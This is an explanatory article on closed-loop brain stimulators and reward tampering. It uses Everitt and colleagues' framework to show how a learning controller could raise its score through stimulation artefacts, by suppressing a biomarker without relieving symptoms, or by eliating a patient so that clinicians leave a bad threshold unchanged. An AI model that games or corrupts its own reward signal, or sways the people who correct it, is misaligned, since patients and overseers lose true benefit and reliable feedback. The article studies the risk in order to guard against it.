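# Brain stimulators that can change the signal they are scored on: reward tampering and its safeguards

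## Brain stimulators that read and write, and what reward tampering means

A brain stimulator is an implant that treats a disorder by delivering small electrical pulses to nervous tissue. The most established kind is deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which a surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. Doctors use DBS mainly for Parkinson's disease, but also for tremor, dystonia (abnormal muscle tone and posture) and some cases of epilepsy and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Conventional DBS runs day and night at settings a clinician chose at the last visit. Newer implants also record the activity of nearby tissue, and some use the recordings to adjust the pulses. These are called closed-loop stimulators, and the rule or program that picks the stimulation is called the controller.

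Many controllers follow fixed rules, but others learn, from trial and error or from past recordings, which stimulation produces the highest score on some measure of brain activity. Because the stimulation changes the same activity being scored, the score can rise even if the patient does not improve. Artificial intelligence researchers call the general problem reward tampering.

### What an electrode records

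Neurons signal to one another with action potentials, brief electrical discharges that travel along the cell. A fine electrode close to a neuron picks up each discharge as a spike, usually tens to hundreds of microvolts in size and under two milliseconds long, according to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*. The electrode also picks up a slower fluctuation, the local field potential (LFP). *LFPy* (Lindén, Hagen and colleagues, 2014) states that the part of a recording above roughly 500 Hz carries information about the firing of nearby cells, while the slow part reflects how those cells combine the inputs they receive. The contacts on a DBS lead are large compared with neurons, and closed-loop systems use them to record the LFP.

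The LFP sums the currents of many cells, which makes it hard to interpret. *Oscillations and Spike Entrainment* adds that field potentials are mostly a consequence of neurons communicating and seldom how they communicate. A change in the LFP means that either the currents near the contact have changed or the amplifier has picked up something else, and neither is enough to establish whether the patient benefits.

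To get from a voltage trace to something a controller can use, the device computes a biomarker, a feature of the signal that stands in for a symptom or state. A Fourier transform splits a stretch of recording into waves of different frequencies, and the device adds up their strength across a chosen band. In Parkinson's disease the band is usually 13 to 30 Hz and the result is beta power. Carter, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, working with a simulated brain, compute it as

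$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_{13}^{30}\left|\hat{f}(x_i)\right|\,df$$

where $x_i$ is the signal from neuron $i$ and $\hat{f}$ is its Fourier transform. (Most definitions of power square the magnitude first.) In a patient, the LFP takes the place of the individual neurons. Either way a complicated recording shrinks to one number, which the device refreshes every few seconds or faster.

Beta power is used as a control signal because it is linked to the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, report that it is exaggerated when patients are off medication and lower when treatment relieves their symptoms. It is tied to slowness of movement and, to a lesser degree, to rigidity. Across patients, it explains only about 17 to 20% of the variation in how severe the motor symptoms are, but they caution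 that this figure does not directly measure the moment-to-moment changes within one person that a controller relies on. Beta also drops when a person moves an arm or a leg and under stimulation at around 130 Hz, as *Long-term consistency of aperiodic and periodic physiomarkers in subthalamic local field potentials* notes. A low reading can therefore reflect symptom relief, movement or the stimulation itself.

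### What a pulse is

Three numbers describe a train of pulses. Amplitude is the strength of the current, typically a few milliamperes. Frequency is the number of pulses per second, and width is how long each pulse lasts. *Machine learning for adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* gives common starting ranges of 130 to 180 Hz for frequency and 60 to 90 microseconds for width.

*Cortico-thalamic tremor circuits and their associations with deep brain stimulation effects* describes how researchers set the stimulation amplitude for patients with essential tremor. They fixed the frequency at 130 Hz and the pulse width at 60 microseconds, then raised the amplitude from 0.5 milliamperes in steps of 0.5 until the patient improved without side effects such as tingling, or until they reached a ceiling of 3.5 milliamperes. The average amplitude was 1.89 milliamperes. At these settings,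 the pulses fill less than 8 milliseconds of every second. Raising the frequency, pulse width or amplitude delivers more charge per second, and a controller may be able to adjust one of these settings or all three.

### Open and closed loops

An open-loop device stimulates without measuring anything. Some implants also record brain signals but don't use them to adjust the stimulation. Monje, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease*, call these sensing-enabled. A closed-loop device uses the signals it records to adjust the stimulation.

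Adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease adjusts stimulation as a brain signal such as beta power rises and falls. US regulators approved the first such system in February 2025. Responsive neurostimulation (RNS), a treatment for epilepsy that drugs do not control, delivers pulses when the implant detects an abnormal pattern. *Using vision transformers for electrographic seizure classification to aid physician review* describes an RNS device that senses and stimulates through the same electrodes. A stimulating brain-computer interface decodes intended movement from the motor cortex to drive a device such as a robotic arm, and provides a sense of touch by stimulating the sensory cortex.

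Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, reserve the word "bidirectional" for that last design because it has two loops, while adaptive DBS has one. Other authors apply the word to any implant that both senses and stimulates. The broader usage is the relevant one for tampering, since all that matters is whether the device can write to the circuit it reads from and whether a score depends on the reading.

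### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does. At each step the program receives a description of the situation (the state), makes a choice (the action) and gets a number back (the reward). The policy is the rule that links states to actions. Training searches for the best policy, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the one that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. Any process that searches for whatever raises a score is an optimizer, including a controller trained this way.

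Researchers at Duke University have tried it on people. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, trained controllers on recorded sessions from four patients and then tested them in the clinic. The state was the last ten beta readings, taken two seconds apart. The action, $a$, was the amplitude for the next two seconds, as a fraction between 0 and 1 of the amplitude the clinicians had chosen for continuous stimulation. The reward was

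$$r = \begin{cases} -0.3\,a & \text{if beta is below a threshold}\\ -1-0.3\,a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The device scores −0.3 per step when it keeps beta below the threshold with full stimulation, and −0.12 when it does so with 40% of the amplitude. If it switches off and beta rises above the threshold, it scores −1. Training therefore favours the weakest stimulation that keeps beta below the threshold.

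This formula does not include how the patient moves or feels. Neither does the reward that Carter and colleagues used in simulation, which puts a weight of 0.68 on suppressing a different brain signal and 0.32 on saving power. Gao and colleagues did measure hand-grasp speed, tremor and the patient's own rating from 1 to 10, but only once per session, at the end of 5 to 20 minutes. That is too rarely to train a controller that acts every two seconds, so they used these measures to judge the controllers instead. A measure like this, which is neither the reward nor computed from the rewarded signal, is an independent outcome. On most of these measures the learned controllers did not differ significantly from continuous stimulation, while using 20 to 55% less energy. This is some reassurance that the controllers in this trial did not lower beta without also helping the patients, although a trial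 with four patients could easily miss a real difference.

The reasons for leaving the patient out of the reward are practical and apply well beyond this trial. Brain signals are always available, while evidence about the person arrives slowly and has gaps.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Beta power in these systems is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal of helping the patient move more easily. Proxies are common in medicine and mostly harmless, but they become a concern when something optimizes them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. It is now known as Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

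*Embedded Agency* follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's earlier classification of four ways this can happen. Each has a plausible counterpart in a stimulator.

- **Regressional.** The proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball. If a clinic tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the lowest beta, part of the winner's lead is noise.
- **Extremal.** Optimization pushes the proxy outside the range where the correlation held. A controller might drive beta to levels that nobody has recorded in a patient who was doing well.
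- **Causal.** Proxy and goal go together only because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model rewarded for long answers: informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it better. Beta and slowness could both stem from the loss of dopamine, in which case suppressing beta might leave some of the slowness where it was.
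- **Adversarial.** The policy actively manipulates the proxy. Reward tampering belongs here.

Optimizing a proxy does not always backfire. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy, and study the average of $G$ among cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$, as $m$ grows. When both parts follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the average goal keeps rising. If the goal has variance 4, the discrepancy has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, this average approaches four fifths of $m$. In another of their examples, very large discrepancies are much likelier than very large values of the goal, and they tend to occur where the goal is low. The average goal then falls towards zero, and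 for one choice of parameters each doubling of the threshold cuts it to about a quarter.

Which of these a given stimulator resembles is an empirical question. The mathematics also leaves out what makes stimulators unusual, which is that they can make the proxy high themselves. It models optimization as selecting the cases in which the proxy happens to be high.

### Reward tampering

The standard treatment, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes the intended reward from the observed reward. The intended reward would encourage the task the designer wants done, while the observed reward is the number that reaches the learning system. That number comes from a reward process, made up of sensors, a program that turns their readings into a score, and sometimes people who revise the program. Reward tampering means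 raising the observed reward by influencing this process, without doing the intended task. A system can influence the information that goes into the process, or the rule or judge that assigns the score. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

Reward tampering differs from exploiting a badly written reward. Suppose a designer rewards low beta activity but forgets to penalize side effects. A controller that keeps the stimulation amplitude high all day could earn an excellent score and leave the patient with impaired speech, a known effect of overstimulation. The sensor is accurate and the reward is computed as written, so the designer can add the missing penalty. Now suppose that some pattern of pulses disturbs the recording, so that computed beta falls while the tissue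 and the symptoms stay the same. This is tampering, and adding terms to the formula may not help if they all depend on the same corrupted reading.

In the awkward case between the two, stimulation might really suppress beta in the tissue but do nothing for the slowness that beta is supposed to indicate. Although no instrument has failed, this can still be tampering by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, which is whether the system has pushed the relationship between the reading and the task-relevant facts beyond its intended range. To apply this criterion to a stimulator, someone has to specify in advance what relationship between beta and symptoms the design assumes.

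A controller can tamper with its reward without having any concept of cheating, because training reinforces any setting that raises the score, however it does so. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most learning systems lacked the capability for serious tampering. That was reasonable for systems that would have to discover a hidden path to their own reward, but it is less reassuring for a brain stimulator whose designers have already given it a way to change the signal it is scored on.

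A brain stimulator acts directly on the tissue that produces its score. In the Duke trial, the two contacts that sensed the LFP sat on either side of the contact that delivered the pulses. Most systems scored on human reactions have to influence people through something like what they see and hear. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media feeds trained to collect "likes" influence users' emotions in order to get more of them. If so, the user still reads the post, reacts and decides whether to press the button, and can also put the phone down. A patient with a stimulator cannot look away from a pulse and may not feel it.

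DBS relieves symptoms by acting on the tissue, so direct access is not in itself a defect. A working treatment would often lower beta after a pulse, but tampering acts through the same electrode and can produce the same reward. Someone reviewing a learning stimulator therefore needs evidence beyond the reward to tell whether the score improved because the person did.

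## Tracing the routes from stimulation to the reward

To judge whether a rising score reflects a recovering patient, a reviewer first needs to list the ways the score can rise. A causal diagram of the device is a good way to find them. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the system's choices, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the system has when it chooses.

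### Drawing the loop

For a stimulator it is easiest to start at the reward and work backwards. Take each quantity in the reward formula, ask what could change it, and carry on until every line ends at the stimulation or at something the device cannot affect. For a controller that earns reward by keeping beta power low, like the one in the Duke trial, the result is roughly this:

```
                     +--> symptom
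                     |
stimulation --> brain state --> recorded signal --> biomarker --> reward
     |                                 ^
     +----------- artefact ------------+
```

The sketch leaves out two arrows. One runs directly from stimulation to reward, because the Duke reward also penalizes energy use. The other runs from the biomarker to the next choice of stimulation. Everitt and colleagues handle this kind of feedback by drawing a new set of nodes for each time step, so the arrows never form a loop.

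The symptom sits on a side branch, with no arrow leading from it to the reward. Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the observed reward. This requires the event to lie on a directed path from one of the system's choices to a reward. The system can therefore raise its reward by changing the brain state but not by relieving the symptom, and the designers are counting on relief to accompany that change.

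In a real patient, easing movement probably lowers beta slightly, because someone who moves more easily may move more, and movement lowers beta. But the controller would get the same reward if the patient moved more for some other reason.

A path is necessary for an instrumental goal but not sufficient, because the effect along it could be zero. The strength of each arrow depends on the physiology, and the evidence is much better for some arrows than for others.

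### The illness improves, or only the biomarker does

On the intended route, stimulation raises the reward by producing a healthier brain state, and there is good evidence for this. *Modulation of subthalamic beta oscillations by movement, dopamine, and deep brain stimulation* reports recordings from seven patients with and without medication and with and without DBS. Beta activity correlated with motor symptoms across all four conditions. Medication mainly lowered the slower part of the beta band, from 13 to 20 Hz, while DBS lowered the whole band. A device that sums activity across the whole band cannot distinguish these two effects.

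The correlation also does not establish causation. Farooqi, Vitek and Escobar Sanabria (2024), in *Deep brain stimulation pulse sequences to optimally modulate frequency-specific neural activity*, point out that high-frequency DBS lowers beta and improves movement, which leaves open whether the drop in beta comes before the improvement, follows it or is unrelated to it. If beta is a by-product, a controller could suppress it without improving the illness.

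Something like this happened on a small scale in a trial of two adaptive controllers. In *Beta-triggered adaptive deep brain stimulation during reaching movement in Parkinson's disease*, He, Baig and colleagues (2023) asked 13 patients to reach for targets on a tablet. One controller switched stimulation on or off based on beta activity averaged over 400 milliseconds, and the other used a 200-millisecond average. The faster controller shortened beta bursts more, as intended, but patients moved no better with it than with the slower one. Both controllers improved movement compared with no stimulation, though tremor improved less than it did under continuous DBS. That fits an older finding, reviewed in *Does suppression of oscillatory synchronisation mediate some of the therapeutic effects*, that the suppression of beta at the cortex tracks relief of slowness and rigidity but not of tremor.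 Beta is therefore already a less reliable measure of benefit for a patient whose main complaint is tremor.

Timing alone can change the signal substantially. Holt, Kormann and colleagues (2019), in *Phase-Dependent Suppression of Beta Oscillations in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, stimulated patients during surgery, next to the subthalamic nucleus, a common DBS target deep in the brain. They sent pulses at close to each patient's own beta frequency, so several in a row sometimes landed by chance at the same point in the wave. When that point was the right one for the patient, beta fell by an average of 22% after two pulses and 47% after five. Runs of pulses at most other points had little effect. The neurons' average firing rate did not change, which suggests that the pulses altered when the cells fired, not how much. The experiment offers no sign that the patients moved better, and earlier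 work that Holt and colleagues cite found that stimulation at beta frequencies can make slowness and rigidity worse.

Farooqi and colleagues took the same idea to its limit in simulation. They model the recorded signal as a sum,

$$y[k] = y_e[k] + b[k]$$

where $b$ is the brain's spontaneous oscillation at time step $k$ and $y_e$ is the wave that the pulses evoke. An optimization program then searches for the pulse sequence that makes the total energy of $y$ as small as possible, within limits on amplitude and frequency. In the model $b$ is the same whether the device stimulates or not. The program succeeds by producing a second wave that cancels the first, and with the objective reversed it finds sequences that amplify the oscillation instead.

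In theory, the two waves cancel in the synaptic currents, which are the inputs the neurons receive, and not only in the recording. *Low-frequency deep brain stimulation reveals resonant beta-band evoked oscillations in the pallidum* reports that the technique has worked in one patient, in whom researchers could suppress or amplify activity between 16 and 22 Hz. It is still unknown whether the technique restores any function. The simulated optimizer also had access to the complete spontaneous signal, which no implant has.

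### The recording changes

The lower line in the diagram runs from the stimulation to the recording without passing through the brain state. Ansó, Benjaber and colleagues (2022) report in *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces* that brain signals measure microvolts, while stimulation artefacts can measure millivolts. Engineers reduce the artefact by recording from two contacts on either side of the stimulating one and subtracting one signal from the other, since a pulse should reach both about equally. The subtraction never removes the artefact completely, because the contacts differ in impedance (their opposition to the current). The typical mismatch was 15 to 20% in the patients whom Ansó and colleagues measured.

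They also tested a controller that switched stimulation on when beta rose and off when it fell, going from zero to full strength in 200 to 300 milliseconds. Each ramp left a voltage swing of more than 50 microvolts in the recording, over ten times the size of the brain's own oscillation. Part of the swing fell within the beta band, so the detector registered a burst, which changed the stimulation and produced another swing. In every patient they tested, the device kept triggering itself regardless of what the brain was doing. Ignoring the signal for 700 milliseconds after each change stopped the loop, but then the device missed the next real burst. In one patient, they eventually got the stimulation to follow the brain again by filtering out more of the slow activity, shortening the analysis window and keeping the current between 2 and 2.6 milliamperes.

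This artefact added beta power, so it would penalise a controller rewarded for keeping beta low, and training would steer the controller away from rapid switching. Distortions that increase the reward are the problem. Suppose the software counts each ignored interval as low beta. A controller could then collect reward by changing the stimulation so often that the device rarely measures the signal.

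Rewards for a *high* signal are more exposed to artefact. Wiest, Tinkhauser and colleagues (2021), in *Subthalamic deep brain stimulation induces finely-tuned gamma oscillations*, recorded from 17 subthalamic nuclei and found a false peak at 65 Hz, half the stimulation frequency, in 11 of them. Eight had another at 80 Hz, caused by the way the equipment sampled the signal. Both peaks lie in the gamma band, roughly 40 to 100 Hz, where some activity accompanies easier movement. A controller rewarded for power at 65 Hz could raise its score through artefact alone. A designer could plausibly choose that frequency. Wong, Mayberg and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, describe a patient whose adaptive device used 65 Hz activity in the cortex as a sign that medication was working. The device reduced both the patient's slowness and involuntary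 movements compared with continuous stimulation, so the signal evidently carried real information.

Some of the peaks that stimulation creates are real. Mathiopoulou, Habets and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma entrainment induced by deep brain stimulation as a biomarker*, found that DBS produced a gamma peak at exactly half the stimulation frequency in 15 of 19 patients on medication. Seven had shown no gamma peak beforehand. The other eight had one at around 78 Hz, which drifted down as the current rose until it locked to half the stimulation frequency. In two patients the peak vanished at higher currents, which an artefact should not do, and it grew during finger tapping in the nine patients who did that task. *Cortico-basal oscillations index naturalistic movements during deep brain stimulation* likewise links the 65 Hz peak to everyday movement. Wiest and colleagues saw new gamma peaks in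 five of 14 patients off medication. Those peaks did not follow the stimulation frequency, and some outlasted the pulses by many seconds, whereas the artefacts stopped when the pulses did.

Even a real peak can be a poor signal to maximize. Patients with the half-frequency peak tapped faster than the four without it, but the strength of the peak did not correlate with how much their tapping improved. The presence of the peak may therefore indicate a good state even if strengthening it brings no further benefit.

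A moving peak creates a further problem because an implant may measure only a narrow frequency band. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* describes an implant that measures a band 5 Hz wide around a chosen peak. In one patient studied by Mathiopoulou and colleagues, the gamma peak moved from about 77 Hz to 65 Hz. A device measuring 74.5 to 79.5 Hz would have recorded a fall in power, although the oscillation had only moved to a lower frequency. Gamma near this frequency often accompanies dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that long-term medication can cause, so a designer might reward a controller for reducing it. But in several patients whose peak moved this way, dyskinesia appeared or got worse under stimulation, so such a controller would have earned more reward as they deteriorated. This evidence is for gamma, and a beta peak may not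 behave the same way.

How much of this matters in a given patient depends on the hardware and the current. The recordings in *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology* were made with stimulation of at most 3 milliamperes, about half the level at which badly matched electrodes would begin to disturb them, and showed no sign of disturbance. He et al. had to discard the data from one hemisphere because artefact had contaminated the beta estimate, probably because of the 3.5-milliampere current, high impedance or both.

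### The judge changes, or the meaning does

Some disorders have no convenient marker like beta, so the obvious source of reward is the person's own report. The diagram then needs a node for the person's judgement, with an arrow into it from the brain state and another from it to the reward. Stimulation can raise the rating either by improving the person's condition or by changing how they judge it.

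Wong and colleagues report that DBS in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward circuitry, helps between half and two thirds of people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. It can also cause hypomania, an elevated and overactive mood. A team working on an adaptive version treats the mirth and talkativeness that stimulation provokes in the clinic as a proxy for this side effect, and so as a warning. A controller trained on mood ratings would very likely count the same mirth as a success. These responses show that stimulation can lift mood within a clinic visit, but not that it changes the standard by which people judge their lives. Such a change would be harder to detect, and nobody in this work set out to measure it.

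The remaining route is slow. Months of stimulation might reshape the circuit so that a given level of beta no longer indicates what it did when the designers chose it. Hoang, Cassar and colleagues (2017), in *Biomarkers and Stimulation Algorithms for Adaptive Brain Stimulation*, mention the idea that closed-loop feedback can remap patterns of neural firing, but they call the work on this largely theoretical. The experimental evidence is thin. *A longitudinal electrophysiological and behavior dataset for PD rat* reports that over five days of closed-loop DBS the device stimulated less and less, and beta stayed low even on the last day. Perhaps the circuit was recovering, or perhaps beta no longer tracked the disease; the beta trace would look the same in both cases. Widge, Boggess and colleagues (2018), in *Altering alpha-frequency brain oscillations with rapid analog feedback-driven neurostimulation*,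 fed a macaque's own 8 to 15 Hz rhythm back into its cortex for ten seconds and found the rhythm stronger for up to a second afterwards, which is far short of a lasting change in what the rhythm indicates.

The relationship between a signal and the symptoms it stands for can also change without the controller causing it. This makes the signal a worse proxy, but it is not tampering. *Diurnal modulation of subthalamic beta oscillatory power in Parkinson's disease patients* reports that beta power falls at night, and a device that treats the fall as symptom relief may stimulate too little.

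### Two kinds of tampering

Everitt and colleagues sort tampering by which part of the reward process gives way. In simplified form, their model is

$$O_t = O(S_t;\,\Theta^O_t), \qquad R_t = R(O_t;\,\Theta^R_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $O_t$ is the observation that reaches the reward function, and $R_t$ is the reward. $\Theta^O$ describes how the observation relates to the facts that matter for the task, and $\Theta^R$ contains the settings of the scoring rule. In the Duke controller, $\Theta^R$ would include the beta threshold and the weight of 0.3 on amplitude, and $\Theta^O$ would describe how the beta reading relates to the patient's slowness.

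Input tampering (RF-input tampering in the paper) means pushing $\Theta^O$ outside its intended range. Reward function tampering means changing $\Theta^R$ by breaking a condition the designers relied on, such as the system not altering the scoring program or the feedback people use to correct that program. Either can be an instrumental goal when a path runs from the system's choices through the altered $\Theta$ to a later reward.

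Two small grid worlds illustrate the difference. In both, the intended task is to push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one, certain squares hold the settings of the reward function, which at first wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The highest-scoring strategy is to step on the square that makes diamonds valuable as well and then collect both. In the other, the reward depends on what a camera shows in the goal area, and the camera sees four squares at a time. The highest-scoring strategy is to stick a fake diamond over each of the four and then walk to the goal. Both strategies take only a few moves.

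If a designer uses a brain signal as *evidence* about health, the danger is input tampering. The rule that beta should stay below a threshold is as sound as before, but the reading is no longer reliable evidence of health. Artefact, a shifted peak and plasticity caused by the stimulation all have this effect. So does real suppression of beta that leaves the symptom in place, if it falls outside the relationship the design assumed.

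The patient's brain is the *judge* if the reward is defined as how satisfied the patient feels. The rating then cannot be wrong, and pulses that alter the patient's standards change the rule that determines the reward, which is reward function tampering. Everitt and colleagues put a 1954 experiment in the same class. In it, rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected food and sleep. The rat both sought the reward and owned the brain that supplied it, whereas with an implant the controller seeks the reward and the patient's brain does the judging.

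The purpose of treating depression is to make the person feel better, and an accurate report of a better mood is not tampering of either kind. In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) describes the framework as splitting observations into states, which the reward function scores, and data, from which the system learns what the reward function should be. A clinician can treat the same mood rating as a state, by reading it as one symptom among several, or as data, by letting the patient's verdict decide what counts as success. Designers have to specify which use they intend, because the safeguards differ.

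Even with a Parkinson's device, stimulation can influence how people correct the reward. It might leave a patient slightly elated, so that the patient tells the clinician all is well and the clinician leaves a badly chosen threshold unchanged. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and count it as a form of reward function tampering. Training could favour such tampering only if the rewards being summed continue past the clinic visit, so a controller that learns from single sessions would get no extra reward from it.

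Everitt and colleagues note that input tampering is naturally limited when a system also needs the corrupted observation for its own decisions, because those decisions get worse. The Duke controller chose its amplitude from the same beta readings that determined its reward, so this limit applies, though probably weakly. If some simple pattern kept the reading low all day, the controller would have few decisions left that a corrupted reading could make worse.

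### An invented example

In this made-up example, a patient's signal and symptom both start at 10, and lower is better for each. The controller can choose between two pulse patterns that use equal energy.

| | Signal | Symptom | Reward (minus the signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before stimulation | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Pattern A | 8 | 8 | −8 |
| Pattern B | 7 | 10 | −7 |

The controller settles on B, which scores one point more than A, but the patient is no better than before surgery. Nothing in the reward record would look wrong, since the score improved by three points and is the best available.

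Suppose the clinic validated its biomarker before the controller existed, using only patterns like A at various strengths. Signal and symptom would have fallen together every time, in perfect correlation. The validation would have been sound for those patterns, but it would not have covered B, and a search for the lowest signal is the kind of process that would find B.

If the designer could also score the symptom, with weight $w$, A's reward would be $-8-8w$ and B's would be $-7-10w$. A would win only if $w$ were greater than one half, so a small weight on the symptom would not change the outcome.

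The example does not specify how B lowers the signal. B might cancel the oscillation in the tissue, move it out of the window or disturb the amplifier. The reward is −7 in each case, so telling these possibilities apart requires a different kind of experiment.

### Electrodes and persuasion

An electrode can change the reward signal just by changing the tissue or the recording. Social media feeds, if they do play on users' emotions to collect "likes", have to influence behaviour, and the attempt can fail at any step between a user seeing the post and pressing the button.

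It is also quicker. At the average beta frequency in the patients of Holt and colleagues, five cycles take about a quarter of a second. Slowness of movement starts to respond to subthalamic stimulation within seconds but can take more than 30 minutes to stabilize, according to Hoang and colleagues. A controller that acts every two seconds would make 900 choices in 30 minutes and receive a score for each one before the slowness had stabilized.

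Patients notice some of what a stimulator does. Fast ramps can cause tingling, and Ansó and colleagues chose ramps that their patients could not feel. This is good care, but it removes a cue that stimulation has changed. A patient would then have to notice the effects of the change, connect them to the device and tell a clinician.

A feed has the advantage in one respect, because it can try millions of posts on millions of people and learn from all of them, while an implant has one patient and a short list of settings.

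### Is there enough room to tamper?

The risk of reward tampering depends on whether any available action scores better than the intended one, and even a controller with a few contacts and one adjustable amplitude may have such an action. In one patient whom Mathiopoulou and colleagues stimulated at 130 Hz, the gamma peak was barely present at 1.0 milliampere, clear at 1.5 and gone at 2.0, as only the amplitude changed. A controller also chooses sequences of settings. Turning stimulation on or off every two seconds allows about a billion patterns in one minute.

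The objection is partly right. A device that decides every two seconds cannot aim pulses at a particular point in a wave that lasts a twentieth of a second, so it cannot produce the effect that Holt and colleagues found. And if there are only five amplitudes, held steady, a clinic can measure the symptom at each one and see whether any behaves like pattern B, which it cannot do for a billion sequences.

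None of this requires an intent to deceive. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal by what a system can cause and what raises its reward, not by what it believes. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes comprehension. The self-triggering controller that Ansó and colleagues tested did not learn and had no reward. It had only a threshold and two levels of current, but it still ended up responding to its own artefact instead of the patient.

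## Finding out how much a device optimizes

The self-triggering that Ansó and colleagues saw was accidental, and they corrected it once they noticed it. An optimizer is riskier because it tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best, even if it scores well for the wrong reason. A reviewer therefore needs to know who or what searches for settings, and how extensively.

Suppose that one setting in a hundred lowers the biomarker without helping the patient, and outscores every setting that does help. A clinician who tries five settings at random has about a 5% chance of trying one of these, and a program that tries 300 has about a 95% chance. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the real one probably differs for every patient, but trying more settings always raises the chance.

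Implants can be sorted into four levels by how much optimizing goes on.

| Level | What the implant does | Who or what optimizes | How tampering could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Delivers a preset burst when it detects a preset pattern | A physician, between visits | The physician adjusts the settings until the device logs fewer events, but the seizures continue |
| Threshold or proportional rule | Raises and lowers the current as a biomarker rises and falls | The clinician who sets the thresholds and current limits | The clinician keeps the settings that make the biomarker look best |
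| Settings tuned by search | Follows a fixed rule between visits | A program that compares many candidates, usually with staff refining its choice | The program picks a setting that alters the signal but not the symptom |
| Policy that keeps learning | Revises its own rule during use | The implant or a linked computer, all the time | The rule drifts towards whatever raises the reward, and nobody reviews each change |

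How much a device optimizes depends on everything that shapes its settings. The code inside the implant is not enough to determine this, because even a very simple rule can come from an extensive search.

### A fixed trigger: responsive neurostimulation

US regulators approved RNS in 2013 for focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain. A surgeon sets the stimulator into the skull and connects two leads, each with four contacts, usually placed where the seizures begin. *A Review of Microelectronic Systems and Circuit Techniques for Electrical Neural Recording* and *Advances in epilepsy surgery* describe the main steps:

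1. Four amplifiers continuously record the activity at the contacts.
2. The device computes simple features of the recording. "Line length" picks up changes in frequency, "area" picks up changes in amplitude, and the "half-wave" tool counts waves that exceed a set height and duration.
3. It compares these features with a pattern that the physician has chosen as a likely sign of a seizure in this patient.
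4. If they match, it delivers a burst, typically 100 to 200 milliseconds of pulses at 100 to 200 Hz and 1.5 to 3 milliamperes. That is between 10 and 40 pulses.
5. The physician can later adjust the pattern or the pulses.

The physician can set the current up to 12 milliamperes, the frequency from 1 to 333 Hz and the pulse width from 40 to 1,000 microseconds, as long as the charge density stays within 25 microcoulombs per square centimetre. A typical pulse of 3 milliamperes and 160 microseconds reaches about a quarter of that limit, given the contact area listed in *Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal cells*.

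The implant has no score to raise, so any tampering would have to come through the physician's adjustments. If the physician goes by the number of detections, a stricter detector will lower the count without preventing any seizures. Stimulation might also change the shape of the abnormal activity so that the detector no longer recognizes it. This kind of device stops sensing while it stimulates, but too briefly to matter. Even 2,000 bursts a day of 200 milliseconds each would hide less than seven minutes of activity.

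The main trial of RNS avoided these problems because patients counted their own seizures in diaries. *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy* (Piper and Tisdall, 2026) describes the double-blind design. After a 12-week baseline, 191 adults received the implant. Four weeks after surgery, the investigators randomly assigned 97 of them to stimulation and 94 to no stimulation for 12 weeks. Seizures fell by an average of 37.9% with stimulation and 17.3% without it. These were difficult cases. According to *Closed-loop Neurostimulation*, the patients had had epilepsy for 20.5 years on average, and about a third had already had surgery for it.

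Seizures also fell in the control group, so anyone who judged the device only by patients receiving stimulation would credit the pulses with the whole 37.9% reduction, when the difference between the groups was about 21 percentage points. *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation* adds that the share of "responders", usually defined as patients whose seizures fall by at least half, did not differ between the groups during the blinded phase.

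The later figures are much better. *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control* gives a median reduction of 44% after one year, 53% after two and 75% after nine. In ordinary practice, *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports reductions of 67% at one year and 82% at three years or more. None of these results was compared with a control group. Writing about a similar long-term study of DBS, Piper and Tisdall warn that patients who do badly may drop out, doctors change medication during the study, and people tire of keeping diaries. All three could inflate the RNS figures too, though they probably don't explain the whole reduction.

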